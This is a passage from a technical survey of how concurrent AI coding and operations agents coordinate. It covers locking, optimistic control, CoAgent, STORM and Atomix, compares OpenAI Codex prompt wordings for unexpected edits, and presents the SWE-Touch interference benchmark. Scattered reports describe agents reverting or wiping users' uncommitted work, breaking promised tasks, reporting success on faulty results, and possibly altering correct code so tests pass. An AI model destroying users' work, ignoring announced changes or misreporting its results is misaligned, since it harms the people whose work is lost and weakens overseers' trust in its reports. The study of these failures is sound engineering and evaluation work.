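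Another pair failed because of a renamed function, even though one agent had announced the change. That agent replaced edit_file, which edited one file, with edit_files, which took a list. The other agent replied that it would continue with the version it could see. After the merge, the program passed a list to code that expected one file name.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to this kind of mistake, where an agent has been told about a change but works as if it had not happened. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a question unanswered.

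#### Newer results

The models in the table are no longer current. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared setups on 47 of the tasks, using the same model in each. One agent alone solved 26 and again did better than a pair using the benchmark's standard setup.

Pairs using the researchers' own system, Relic, solved 28. When agents in Relic run into repeated problems, they propose working rules, such as requiring another agent to review any change to a shared interface. Software then enforces the rules the group approves. Relic's lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but its pairs avoided the loss that the standard pairs suffered.

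Du and colleagues excluded 183 tasks from the full benchmark as broken, and Relic solved 371 of the remaining 469. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the comparison systems used different models. The earlier percentages may also be too low, because they count the broken tasks. If no agent could have passed those tasks, GPT-5's rates would rise to 67% alone and 39% in pairs, though the relative gap would stay the same.

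Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports the *CooperBench* team's view that better prompts will not solve the problem and that models need training in collaboration. The results from Relic and from Muku's planner suggest that rules and plans can also help, without retraining. When two features are known to overlap, it is even simpler to give both to one agent. This loses the time saved by working in parallel, but the evidence from *CooperBench* favours it.

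### Merging while the agents write

Another approach avoids the late merge by having agents edit one live document, as people do in Google Docs. Pugachev (2025) tested this in *CodeCRDT* with a conflict-free replicated data type, which stores text so that every copy ends up identical, whatever order the edits arrive in.

One agent writes an outline with gaps marked as tasks. Up to five others then claim the gaps and fill them in. To claim a task, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds for other claims to arrive, and checks whether its name is still there. If the agent crashes, its claim expires after 120 seconds.

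Pugachev ran each of six small web programming tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times with them working one after another, for a total of 600 trials. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Change in time | Change in amount of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
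| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

On the three tasks that became slower, the parallel agents also wrote about two to three times as much code. Pugachev notes that they were faster per character on five of the six tasks, and argues that the extra code, not the coordination, explains the slowdowns. But a user has to wait for the whole program, however much code it contains, and the agents may have written more because each one worked on its part separately. The experiment doesn't show whether working separately caused the extra code.

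No edits were lost and nobody had to resolve a textual conflict, but the combined code still contained duplicate declarations and mismatched types. Pugachev estimates from 60 runs that 5–10% had such conflicts, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which are hard to reconcile with that estimate. Live merging therefore removes textual conflicts without solving the problem of the renamed function, though it does let agents see each other's changes sooner.

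### What worktrees still share

Agents in separate worktrees can still interfere with each other through Git. Emacs Redux notes that worktrees share stashed changes, so an agent that runs "git stash pop" can bring another agent's changes into its own worktree. The same command mixed up the agents' work on Bun.

The separation can also fail. Aident AI's *Claude Code Subagents Sharing a Worktree?* describes user reports of helper agents that had separate worktrees but still changed each other's working directory or wrote files into the main one. It recommends letting only one agent write at a time until somebody has checked every directory.

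Worktrees separate only files. According to OpenReplay, agents on the same machine still share resources such as ports (the numbered addresses through which programs receive connections), databases and the storage used by Docker containers. Suppose agent A starts a test version of the online shop on port 3000. B's server cannot use the same port, so B's tests may connect to A's server instead and pass without running B's code.

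If A and B share a database, A might remove a column that B's code needs. B's tests would then fail, and B might change correct code to fit A's unfinished design.

Projects often keep passwords and other credentials in a file called .env, which Git does not track, so a new worktree lacks it. OpenReplay advises copying the file before starting an agent, but an unchanged copy gives every agent the same access to the same database and outside services.

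OpenReplay recommends giving each worktree its own port and database. That works for test systems, but there is usually only one production database or payment provider account, so agents with credentials for it share it even when they work in separate worktrees.

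## Two agents changing one live system

Agents that share a production system can't avoid each other by working on separate copies of it. *CoAgent* describes a measured run in which two agents worked on the same live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of computers, called a cluster. For each program, it keeps a deployment that specifies which image (a packaged version of the program) to run and how many copies to run.

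A faulty update had left three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) running the wrong image. Agent A had to find them all and restore the correct image.

Agent B's task was to prepare a canary release of geo, a trial version that would later receive a small share of user traffic. B had to look up geo's current image and use it to create a new deployment called geo-canary.

| Time | What happens |
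|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary with the faulty image |
| 8.2 s | A restores the right image in geo, profile and reservation |

Both agents reported success, but geo-canary still had the faulty image. Geo-canary had no running copies yet, so nothing failed and no alarm went off. Users would have received the faulty version at the next release.

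Each agent did its task correctly given what it had read. *CoAgent* concludes that neither made a reasoning error and that no stronger model would have acted differently. The second claim may go too far, because A's final check listed geo-canary. A judged it to be outside the incident, but a more suspicious agent might have looked at its image.

If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have had the right image.

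| Order | What happens to the canary |
|---|---|
| A, then B | B copies the repaired image |
| B, then A | A finds four faulty deployments, including the canary, and repairs them all |
| Both at once | The canary keeps the faulty image |

Database researchers call a concurrent run serializable if running the same tasks one at a time, in some order, would give the same result. This run was not serializable, because A's list did not contain the canary, as if A had gone first, but B read the faulty image, as if B had gone first.

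### Taking turns or dividing the writes

The simplest remedy is to run the agents one at a time. In this example, that took 50.2 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds when they ran together without coordination.

Another common remedy is to divide up what each agent may change. These agents had already done this. A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one, but the problem came from what they read.

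*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives a similar example with money. A team has a daily budget of 10 credits and has spent 9. Two agents are each about to transfer 1 credit. Each checks the budget, finds room for its transfer, and goes ahead. The team has now spent 11 credits, even though the transfers came from different accounts.

### Two-phase locking

Locking each resource only while an agent reads or changes it would not have helped. A would have locked the list of deployments, read it and released it, and later locked geo to repair it. B could still have read geo and created the canary between those two locks.

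Eswaran, Gray and colleagues showed in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* that an agent must not request new locks after releasing one. This rule is the basis of two-phase locking, in which an agent first collects locks and then releases them. If every agent follows the rule, the result always matches that of running the agents one at a time in some order. Several agents can hold a read lock on the same thing, but a write lock excludes all other agents. In the version that *CoAgent* tested, agents keep all their locks until they finish.

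Eswaran and colleagues also argued that a lock should cover a logical set of data, such as "all deployments", instead of particular records. Locks on particular records would have missed the canary, which did not exist when A listed the deployments.

When the researchers replayed the example with two-phase locking, the agents deadlocked:

1. Both agents read widely at the start and kept their read locks.
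2. B wanted to create the canary, but A's lock covered the whole list of deployments, so B waited for A.
3. A wanted to repair geo, but B had a read lock on it, so A waited for B. The deadlock was complete after about 16 seconds.
4. The system cancelled B's work and released its locks, and A made its repairs.
5. B started again. Its first read had to wait until A finished, and then B redid everything.

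The canary ended up with the right image, but the run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than taking turns. Agents that read before they write are prone to this kind of deadlock, because each can hold a read lock on something the other needs to change.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) measured in *Atomix* how the duration of a lock affects conflicts between agents. Their agents tried to cancel or modify the same customer orders, with a small language model planning each change. Without locks, groups of four made an average of 3 conflicting changes per run, and groups of eight made 7. Locking an order only during each action left both figures unchanged. A lock held for the whole task prevented every conflict, but it also delayed agents working on different orders.

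### Optimistic concurrency control

With optimistic control, agents don't wait for each other. In the classical form, each agent makes its changes in a private buffer. When it finishes, the system checks whether anyone has since changed what the agent read. If so, the agent starts again; otherwise, its changes take effect.

A live cluster has no such buffer, because an agent often has to make a change and see its effect before continuing. *CoAgent* therefore ran this method on its own software, which can undo changes.

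In the replay, both agents worked to the end without interruption. B had started by listing everything in the cluster, so each of A's three repairs changed something B had read. A finished first, and B failed the check, discarded about 32 seconds of work and started again. The run took 63.7 seconds, the longest of all.

Only one field in B's deployment was wrong, but B could not tell which one from the failed check. Yang and colleagues suggest that a rejection should include details of the conflict so that the model can adapt. This takes more model time than a bare instruction to retry, and the model must be able to use the details.

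In the test by Mohammadi and colleagues, optimistic control also prevented every conflict, by rejecting an average of 3 changes per run with four agents and 7 with eight. Without it, the same average number of changes had caused conflicts.

### How CoAgent repairs conflicts

A database program can't tell whether a change to something it read actually matters, but a language model often can. CoAgent therefore lets agents proceed and informs them of relevant changes. It works as follows:

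1. **Order.** CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. They still work at the same time, but the result should be what they would have produced one after the other in that order.
2. **Reads.** An agent's reads include changes by agents ahead of it in the order, but not by those behind it. To achieve this, CoAgent may use a saved copy, a recording of an earlier result, or a temporary reversal of the later agents' changes.
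3. **Notifications.** If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent before its next step. That agent judges whether its plan still holds and repairs only what the change affects.
4. **Misplaced writes.** If two changes arrive in the wrong order and this affects the result, CoAgent reverses the lower-ranked agent's change, applies the other one, and then reapplies the first.

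In the replay, A ranked above B. A repaired geo at 15.7 seconds, later than in the original timeline, and CoAgent notified B. B read geo again, worked out that only the canary's image was affected, and corrected it with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The run took 32.8 seconds, only a second longer than with no coordination.

If B had ranked first, CoAgent would have notified A about the new deployment, and A would have had to repair the canary.

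#### Why notifications go only one way

Suppose x and y are both 16. Agent 1 has to set x to half of y, and agent 2 has to set y to half of x. If each were notified of the other's changes, they could enter a livelock, both writing 8, then 4 in response, then 2, and so on.

When agent 1 is ranked first, it sets x to 8 and receives no information about y. Agent 2 learns that x is 8, sets y to 4 and stops. The result is the same as if agent 2 had started after agent 1 finished.

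#### Why some writes have to move

Suppose a deployment runs one copy of a program. Agent 1 has to set the number of copies to three, and agent 2 has to add two. If they act in that order, the result should be five copies. If agent 2 acts first, it raises the number from one to three, and agent 1 then sets it to three, which changes nothing. CoAgent would reverse agent 2's addition, apply agent 1's change and add two again, giving five.

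To reverse a change, CoAgent needs an inverse action, an idea it takes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones so that it would not hold up other work for its whole length. If the series could not be completed, the database would run compensating transactions to correct the part already done.

Before a tool in CoAgent changes the system, it must prepare the operation that would undo the change, because the information needed to do so may be gone afterwards. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its contents.

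### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

The researchers then compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks. They took five tasks from WorkBench, which simulates office work such as email and scheduling, and five from AIOpsLab, which has agents diagnose and repair programs on a live cluster. For each task, they wrote a second one designed to conflict with it.

They ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. A run counted as correct if its result matched that of running the agents one after the other, in either order. In the table, 1 is the speed or token cost of running the agents one after the other. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and users usually pay by the token.

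| Method | Correct runs | Speed | Token cost | Interruptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than 13% | 1.04 | Well above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | Far more than 13% | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of taking turns | 1.4 | 1.15 | None |

Two agents working at the same time without coordination finished only about 1.5 times as fast as when they took turns, because a pair finishes only when its slower agent does.

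The researchers chose every pair to conflict, so the 13% is not a typical success rate. If 2% of the pairs in an ordinary workspace conflicted like this, and 87% of those went wrong, about 1.7% of all pairs would go wrong.

For the same reason, locking and optimistic control would probably do better in ordinary use. The next table mixes conflicting pairs with pairs that don't conflict. It is based on the assumption that, under every method, pairs that don't conflict run 1.5 times as fast as they would by taking turns.

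| Share of pairs that conflict | Locking | Optimistic control | CoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| 100% | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.40 |

CoAgent's advantage is small when conflicts are rare. But agents often search whole repositories or list whole clusters, so much of what they read is irrelevant to their task. Locking and optimistic control treat a change to any of this data as a conflict, which could push both methods towards the lower rows even when few pairs really clash.

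### Checking every file an agent has read

STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, applies optimistic control to code. A manager agent divides the work by file among several engineer agents, which all edit the same directory. STORM accepts an engineer's write only if none of the files that engineer has read have changed since. If it rejects the write, it returns the current text of the target file, the changes made to that file, and a list of any other files that have changed since the engineer read them.

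An engineer therefore loses one edit instead of the whole task. Engineers also leave a short comment above each block they change, with their name and the purpose of the change.

The check does not catch every conflict. If the deployments in the canary example had been files, STORM's rule would have accepted both agents' changes. Geo had not changed when B created the canary. When A made its repairs, the three files it had read were also unchanged, and it had never read the canary, which was a new file.

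The researchers tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python projects with their code removed. Agents have to rewrite the code so that each project's tests pass. STORM and the worktree system used up to four engineers.

| Model and measure | One agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, average per project | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, share of all tests | 20.7% | 24.6% | 46.2% |
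| Qwen 3.6 Plus, average per project | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, share of all tests | 34.0% | 16.7% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, average per project | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, share of all tests | 26.8% | 18.5% | 32.3% |

STORM beat separate worktrees in every row. It also passed more tests in total than a single agent, mainly because it did better on large projects. But the single agent had a higher average per project with two of the three models, and it was cheaper. With Sonnet, the single agent cost about $66 and STORM about $292.

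The averages depend heavily on a few projects. With Sonnet, the worktree system passed 5.8% of the tests for the pyjwt project, while STORM passed all of them. That project alone accounts for almost 6 points of STORM's 18.7-point lead over worktrees.

On PaperBench, where agents write the code for published research papers, the results with Sonnet were closer. STORM scored 74.1, worktrees 72.7 and the single agent 68.7.

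Much of STORM's advantage came from the comments, a coordination signal that other engineers see whenever they read the file. Without them, Sonnet's average per project fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, and its share of all tests fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, only 2 points above the worktree system. The write check alone seems to have contributed less.

Allowing up to eight engineers raised Sonnet's average to 87.1%. It also increased the share of first-round tasks that touched another engineer's files to 35%, from 22% when the limit was four.

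### Agreeing who goes first

CoAgent imposes an order, but agents can also negotiate one. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a set of messages for agents that work for different people, where nobody has authority over all of them. Each agent announces what it plans to change before it starts, and a coordinating program looks for overlaps.

In one demonstration, a Claude agent working for Alice planned to fix a security flaw, and another working for Bob planned to remove duplicated code. Their plans overlapped on two files. The coordinator asked each agent separately how to proceed, and both said the security fix should go first.

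The agreement settled the order, but the version check was still necessary because Bob's agent submitted a change based on the original files. Alice's fix had already changed those files, so the coordinator rejected the submission, and Bob's agent redid its work on the new version.

This case was easy because one task was clearly more urgent. If both agents insist on going first, they can ask an arbiter to decide. If nobody resolves the dispute in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the contested files. If the agents lose the coordinator itself, the protocol lets them continue to read and plan, but they must not change anything shared until it returns.

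### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can't take back an email or a payment. CoAgent holds such actions until every agent ahead in the order has finished, so agents that take them lose some of the benefit of working in parallel.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with workflows that failed or were cancelled and should not have sent an email. A system that relied on undoing its actions sent 400 of 500 such emails. Atomix, which held each email until the rest of the workflow had succeeded, sent none of them and still delivered all 500 legitimate ones.

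When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, 300 unwanted emails were sent. The protection therefore depends on somebody classifying every tool correctly.

Undoing an action also does not undo the effects it had in the meantime. If the canary had been receiving traffic, correcting its image would not have helped users who had already encountered the fault.

### Changes that the software misses

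CoAgent can only notify agents about changes that pass through it. If a person or another agent runs a command directly on the cluster, nobody receives a notification and CoAgent has no inverse for the change.

CoAgent's agents therefore need tools that declare what they read and change, so they can't use an ordinary command line. To avoid writing all of these tools by hand, CoAgent has a separate agent build them on request. Starting with none, this agent built 25 tools over 71 AIOpsLab tasks. Twelve of the tools changed the cluster, and the agent found a working inverse for each.

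STORM does let its engineers use the command line. It can detect file changes made that way afterwards, but it can't block them.

Tracking what an agent has read is also hard. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a system that infers this from agents' web requests, so agents don't have to declare it. In its main test, requests made during a step revealed only 26.1% of the shared information that agents drew on in that step. A record of the whole session captured more, but Khan estimates that it still covered less than 70% of the information the agents used.

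Khan also found a case where preventing lost updates made the result worse. When several agents wrote one document together, the final text contradicted itself in every run with S-Bus, compared with 85.6% of runs without it. S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution, including conflicting ones, whereas without it agents overwrote some of these.

Even an unchanged file may no longer be valid. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's certificate. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is thinking, the file stays the same, so a version check passes. The agent has to check with the issuer too, and the certificate has to remain valid until the order goes through.

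### Misjudged notifications and outdated approvals

CoAgent's method also depends on the model's judgement. In 5 of its 100 test runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether the change affected its task. A stronger model might do better, but even a 5% chance of misjudging each important notification, independent of the others, would give an agent a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong out of 20. The comparison used only two agents at a time, so it does not show how often agents in a large group would make these mistakes.

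Even when an agent asks a person for approval, the decision can be based on outdated information. In Peng and Wu's budget example, suppose the first agent asks a person to approve a transfer when the team has spent 9 of its 10 credits. While the person is deciding, the second agent spends the last credit. The person then approves the transfer, which would now take the team over its limit.

Peng and Wu describe two ways to prevent this. The system can reserve the credit while the person decides, which may block other agents' transfers. Or it can check the budget again after approval and refuse the transfer if the money is gone.

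## The written rule in OpenAI's Codex for edits the agent did not make

CoAgent and STORM can notify an agent of other agents' changes because those changes pass through their software. Most coding agents have no such system, so an agent that finds somebody else's edits in pricing.py has to rely on its training and its prompt, the written instructions the model receives before the user's task.

OpenAI publishes prompts for its coding agent, Codex. It rewrote the rule for unexpected edits twice between October 2025 and about April 2026. The agent stopped for any such edit under the first wording and nearly always carries on under the third.

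### Three wordings

Under OpenAI's *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* (2025), the prompt for GPT-5-Codex, an agent that notices changes it did not make while it is working must "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed". The prompt for a later model, OpenAI's *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md* (2026), still had this instruction in January 2026, and so does the prompt in OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*.

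Under the second wording, the agent stops only for changes that "directly conflict with your current task" and otherwise continues working. Under the third, it ignores unrelated changes, works with those that affect its task, and asks only if they make the task impossible.

| Model | Approximate period | When the agent asks about an unexpected change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex | From October 2025 | Always |
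| Probably GPT-5.4 | From March 2026 | If the change directly conflicts with the task |
| Probably GPT-5.5 | From April 2026 | If the change makes the task impossible |

The last two rows are less certain because both wordings come from Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an anonymous and undated comparison. When OpenAI added GPT-5.4 to Codex, its list of models still had the first wording for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the second wording probably belongs to GPT-5.4. The third appears to belong to GPT-5.5, because the GPT-5.5 prompt in a modified copy of Codex on Docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, opens almost exactly like the newer prompt in the comparison.

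Under the first wording, the agent would ask about the edits in pricing.py however small they are. Under the second, it would probably ask too, because the half-finished logic is in the code it has to correct. Under the third, it would read the edits, fit its own correction around them, and probably never ask.

#### Conflicts with other instructions

The first prompt also has rules for directories that already contain uncommitted changes. The agent ignores changes in unrelated files and tries to work with changes in files it has recently touched. These rules are compatible with the stop rule if that rule covers only changes that appear after the agent starts. But if the agent first opens pricing.py twenty minutes into its task, it may not know whether the edits in that file were there at the start. Saving a copy of all uncommitted changes before starting would let it check.

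Stopping also conflicts with instructions to finish the job. Under the GPT-5.3-Codex prompt, the agent should not end its turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". The GPT-5-Codex prompt describes a setting in which the agent is not allowed to ask for approval to run commands and must work around obstacles. If a user starts an agent with that setting and goes to bed, and the agent stops to ask about pricing.py, the discounts could stay broken until morning.

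### What stayed the same

All three wordings come with a ban on reverting changes the agent did not make, unless the user requests it. The prompts also forbid destructive Git commands unless the user requests or approves them. Their two examples are "git reset --hard", which caused trouble in the Bun project, and "git checkout --", which discards a file's uncommitted edits. Sottiaux (2025) added a rule against amending commits (rewriting the latest saved snapshot) unless the user asks.

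Wrongly discarding an edit is harder to undo than wrongly keeping it, which helps explain why these bans survived. A person can remove an unwanted edit later, but if an agent discards an uncommitted edit, there may be no copy left to restore.

The bans don't list every way to lose work. The examples leave out `git stash`, which mixed up the Bun agents' changes, although an agent might infer that it is banned too. An agent can also erase edits by saving an old version of a whole file. The prompts reduce this risk by having Codex make most edits with the `apply_patch` tool, which removes and adds only the specified lines.

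### Training against reverting

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits. So, in addition to instructing the model in the prompt, OpenAI trained it with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them.

The system card also mentions extra instructions in Codex meant to ensure that the model clarifies conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. The first wording went beyond that purpose by covering every unexpected change, and the second is closer to it.

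OpenAI later added a harder test. After a long run, an agent has to undo its own changes while leaving a simulated user's changes in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) give these scores, where 1 is best:

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Reverted its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
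| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test and worse on the other two. Avoiding destructive commands is evidently a different skill from tracking who made which edits. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the harder task, but GPT-5.5 still scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work. An agent that commits its own changes as it goes would not have to track them itself, because Git would record them.

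### When another agent made the edits

The first prompt attributes existing changes to the user. The second adds that software may have generated them, and the third tells the agent to assume that either the user made them or software generated them. None mentions another agent, although OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mention workspaces with changes from "users or even other agents".

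The attribution matters because a user normally has authority over the code and can explain an edit. If another agent made the edit, the user may never have seen it and may not know whether it is finished. Two Codex agents in one directory could also mistake each other's work for the user's. Suppose agent A renames a function in two of five places. Agent B assumes that the user wants the new name and changes the other three. A then finds B's changes and takes them as confirmation, even if the rename was a mistake.

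The wordings also have different effects when both agents follow the same one:

| Agent A's rule | Agent B's rule | Likely result when each notices the other's edits |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | First wording | Both stop, and the user gets two questions |
| Third wording | Third wording | Both continue and try to fit around each other |
| First wording | Third wording | A stops and B continues |

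The mixed case can happen because OpenAI let users keep GPT-5.3-Codex after GPT-5.4 came out. The different rules would then break the symmetry by accident, though A would still be waiting for an answer.

A rule to stop at unexpected changes works poorly when an agent delegates work. For example, one development branch of the GPT-5-Codex prompt requires the agent to hand every round of testing and fixing to a separate session and wait for a summary. The main agent will therefore regularly find changes it did not make, and it can treat them as expected only if the summary describes them well enough.

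*Preserve Unowned Work* is better suited to several agents. It lists users, other agents, generators and earlier unfinished work as possible sources of an edit, and protects the edit in every case. An agent should also avoid moving or reformatting such work merely because it is nearby. If the work gets in the way, the agent inspects it and adapts, and asks before removing or rewriting it. The agent doesn't have to guess who made the edit, which it could not learn from git.

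The Cursor user's bug report shows a real need for such a rule. A ban on destructive commands addresses the clean-up that reportedly wiped the user's work, but it would not stop the agents from overwriting each other's changes in the first place.

### How many questions each wording produces

A rough example with invented numbers shows what OpenAI gains by narrowing the rule. It assumes the agent classifies every change correctly.

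| Type of unexpected change | Cases in 100 | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | 70 | Ask | Continue | Continue |
| Affects the task but is compatible with it | 20 | Ask | Continue | Continue |
| Conflicts with the task, which is still possible | 8 | Ask | Ask | Continue |
| Makes the task impossible | 2 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| **Total questions** | | **100** | **10** | **2** |

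If each question takes 10 minutes, as in the rule for pricing.py, the totals are 1,000, 100 and 20 minutes. Moving from the second wording to the third saves 80 minutes but leaves the agent to resolve eight conflicts alone. If a wrong decision wastes 60 minutes, the change is worthwhile as long as the agent gets fewer than about 17% of them wrong. If a wrong decision destroys 600 minutes of work, the limit is 1.7%.

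The ban on reverting makes the third wording easier to defend, because the ban should keep most mistakes out of the 600-minute class. The weak point is classification, since an agent that doesn't recognise a conflict won't ask about it under either the second or the third wording.

### Asking without stopping

Newer models can ask and carry on. Normally a model pauses when it calls a tool, such as one that puts a question to the user. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes an alternative in which the model keeps working:

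1. The developer marks the question tool as asynchronous.
2. The model calls the tool, and the application shows the question to the user.
3. The model continues with other work.
4. When the user answers, the application returns the answer with the identifier of the original call, so the model can match it to the question.

OpenAI introduced this with GPT-6, along with a way for users to send corrections while the model is working. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends the method for clarifications, with the model continuing work that does not depend on the answer. A prompt suggested in the guide tells the model to stop completely only for a significant change in the task's scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision the user has to make, or an irreversible or destructive action.

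In the pricing.py example, the agent could ask whether anyone is still working on the file and investigate why the discounts are wrong while it waits. If it has 8 minutes of such work and the answer takes 10, asking delays it by 2 minutes instead of 10. Under the earlier rule, if a collision wastes 60 minutes, the agent should then ask whenever the chance that another agent is active is above 2/60, or about 3%, down from 17%. Many more situations would justify a question, which could overload the person answering, as happened to Waymo's staff.

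The agent also has to judge correctly which work is independent. Tests for the discount code may look independent, but they need to call the function by its final name, so the agent may have to redo them if the rename stays.

An answer can be out of date by the time it reaches the agent. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) explains that users of Codex's terminal program cannot submit or skip a question while the agent's thread is unavailable, which prevents stale deliveries, meaning answers sent to a session that can't receive them. This restriction does not detect whether pricing.py has changed since the agent asked, so the agent should read the file again before acting on the answer.

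Another variant limits how long the agent waits. In the AI agent OpenClaw, a question asked with the *Ask user* tool expires after 30 seconds to an hour, depending on the setting, and the agent then continues with its best judgement. This keeps an unattended agent from waiting all night, but silence is a poor reason to delete somebody's edits, so a ban on reverting has to remain in force after the question expires. Only the main session has the tool, so a helper agent that finds unexpected edits has to decide for itself or report them to the main agent.

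### Claude Code's rule

Claude Code's corresponding guidance depends mainly on what the agent is about to do, regardless of who made the existing edits. According to a third-party copy of its prompt, Claude Code Sourcemap's *Executing Actions with Care*, the agent may freely take local, reversible actions such as editing files and running tests. By default, it asks before taking actions that are hard to reverse, affect shared systems or are otherwise risky. Approval for one action, such as pushing commits to a shared repository, does not cover the same action in every other context.

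The reason given for this in the prompt is that pausing does little harm compared with losing work. This is true when a person is available to answer, but an unattended agent may pause for hours.

This scheme is hard to apply to files that several agents edit. Editing pricing.py is local, which suggests the agent needn't ask first, but the edit isn't reversible if it overwrites another agent's uncommitted work. The agent can make it reversible by copying the file before editing.

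Software can enforce part of such a rule. Anthropic lets developers supply a function that runs when Claude requests a tool that no earlier permission rule has approved. The function can show the request to the user, who allows or rejects it. This works even if the model fails to follow its instructions, but only for actions not approved in advance. If a user has already approved all file edits, the function won't run when the agent edits pricing.py.

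### Testing agents with plausible wrong edits

Tan and colleagues' experiment, called SWE-Touch, tests what agents do when somebody changes the code they are repairing. The average loss of 7.7 percentage points came from edits that the researchers had designed to get in the way:

1. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests that check the solution.
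2. Three models attempted each task. The researchers looked for code that all of them had changed or, failing that, read.
3. A separate agent, which had access to the correct repair, wrote a small edit near that code. Each edit reflected a plausible misunderstanding and changed seven lines on average.
4. The researchers checked that the edit did not solve the task by itself. In 150 tasks, they confirmed that the correct repair failed when combined with it. In 42 others, the correct repair no longer fitted the edited code. The remaining eight tasks had no suitable edit, so the agents received only messages.
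5. When the agent being tested read or changed the affected code, software inserted the edit and sent a message from a simulated user claiming credit for it. This could happen three times per run, with increasingly firm messages. By the third, the user insisted that the agent stop reverting the edit.

In one task, the web framework Django saved a renamed record to the wrong database. The user's edit made the function return early for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 corrected the faulty line but left the early return in place, so the corrected line never ran for other databases.

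These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. Tan and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding.

| Model | Working alone | With wrong edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
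| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

Models that performed well alone did not always cope with interference. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when working alone but eighth with the edits. Interference also hurt the two strongest models on some longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8, though neither lost any on another harder set.

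#### Silent edits and harmless edits

Each edit in the main test came with a message, so the test is more about a weak and misleading signal than about silence. A smaller test with four models separated the message from the edit. The edit without a message is closest to the situation with pricing.py. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Message only | Silent edit | Edit and message |
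|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Average | +0.9 | −4.3 | −4.6 |

Each figure comes from one run of the 200 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. On average, announcing the edit did not help, but the user also vouched for it, which may have cancelled any benefit from knowing about it. A neutral notice that a file had changed might do better.

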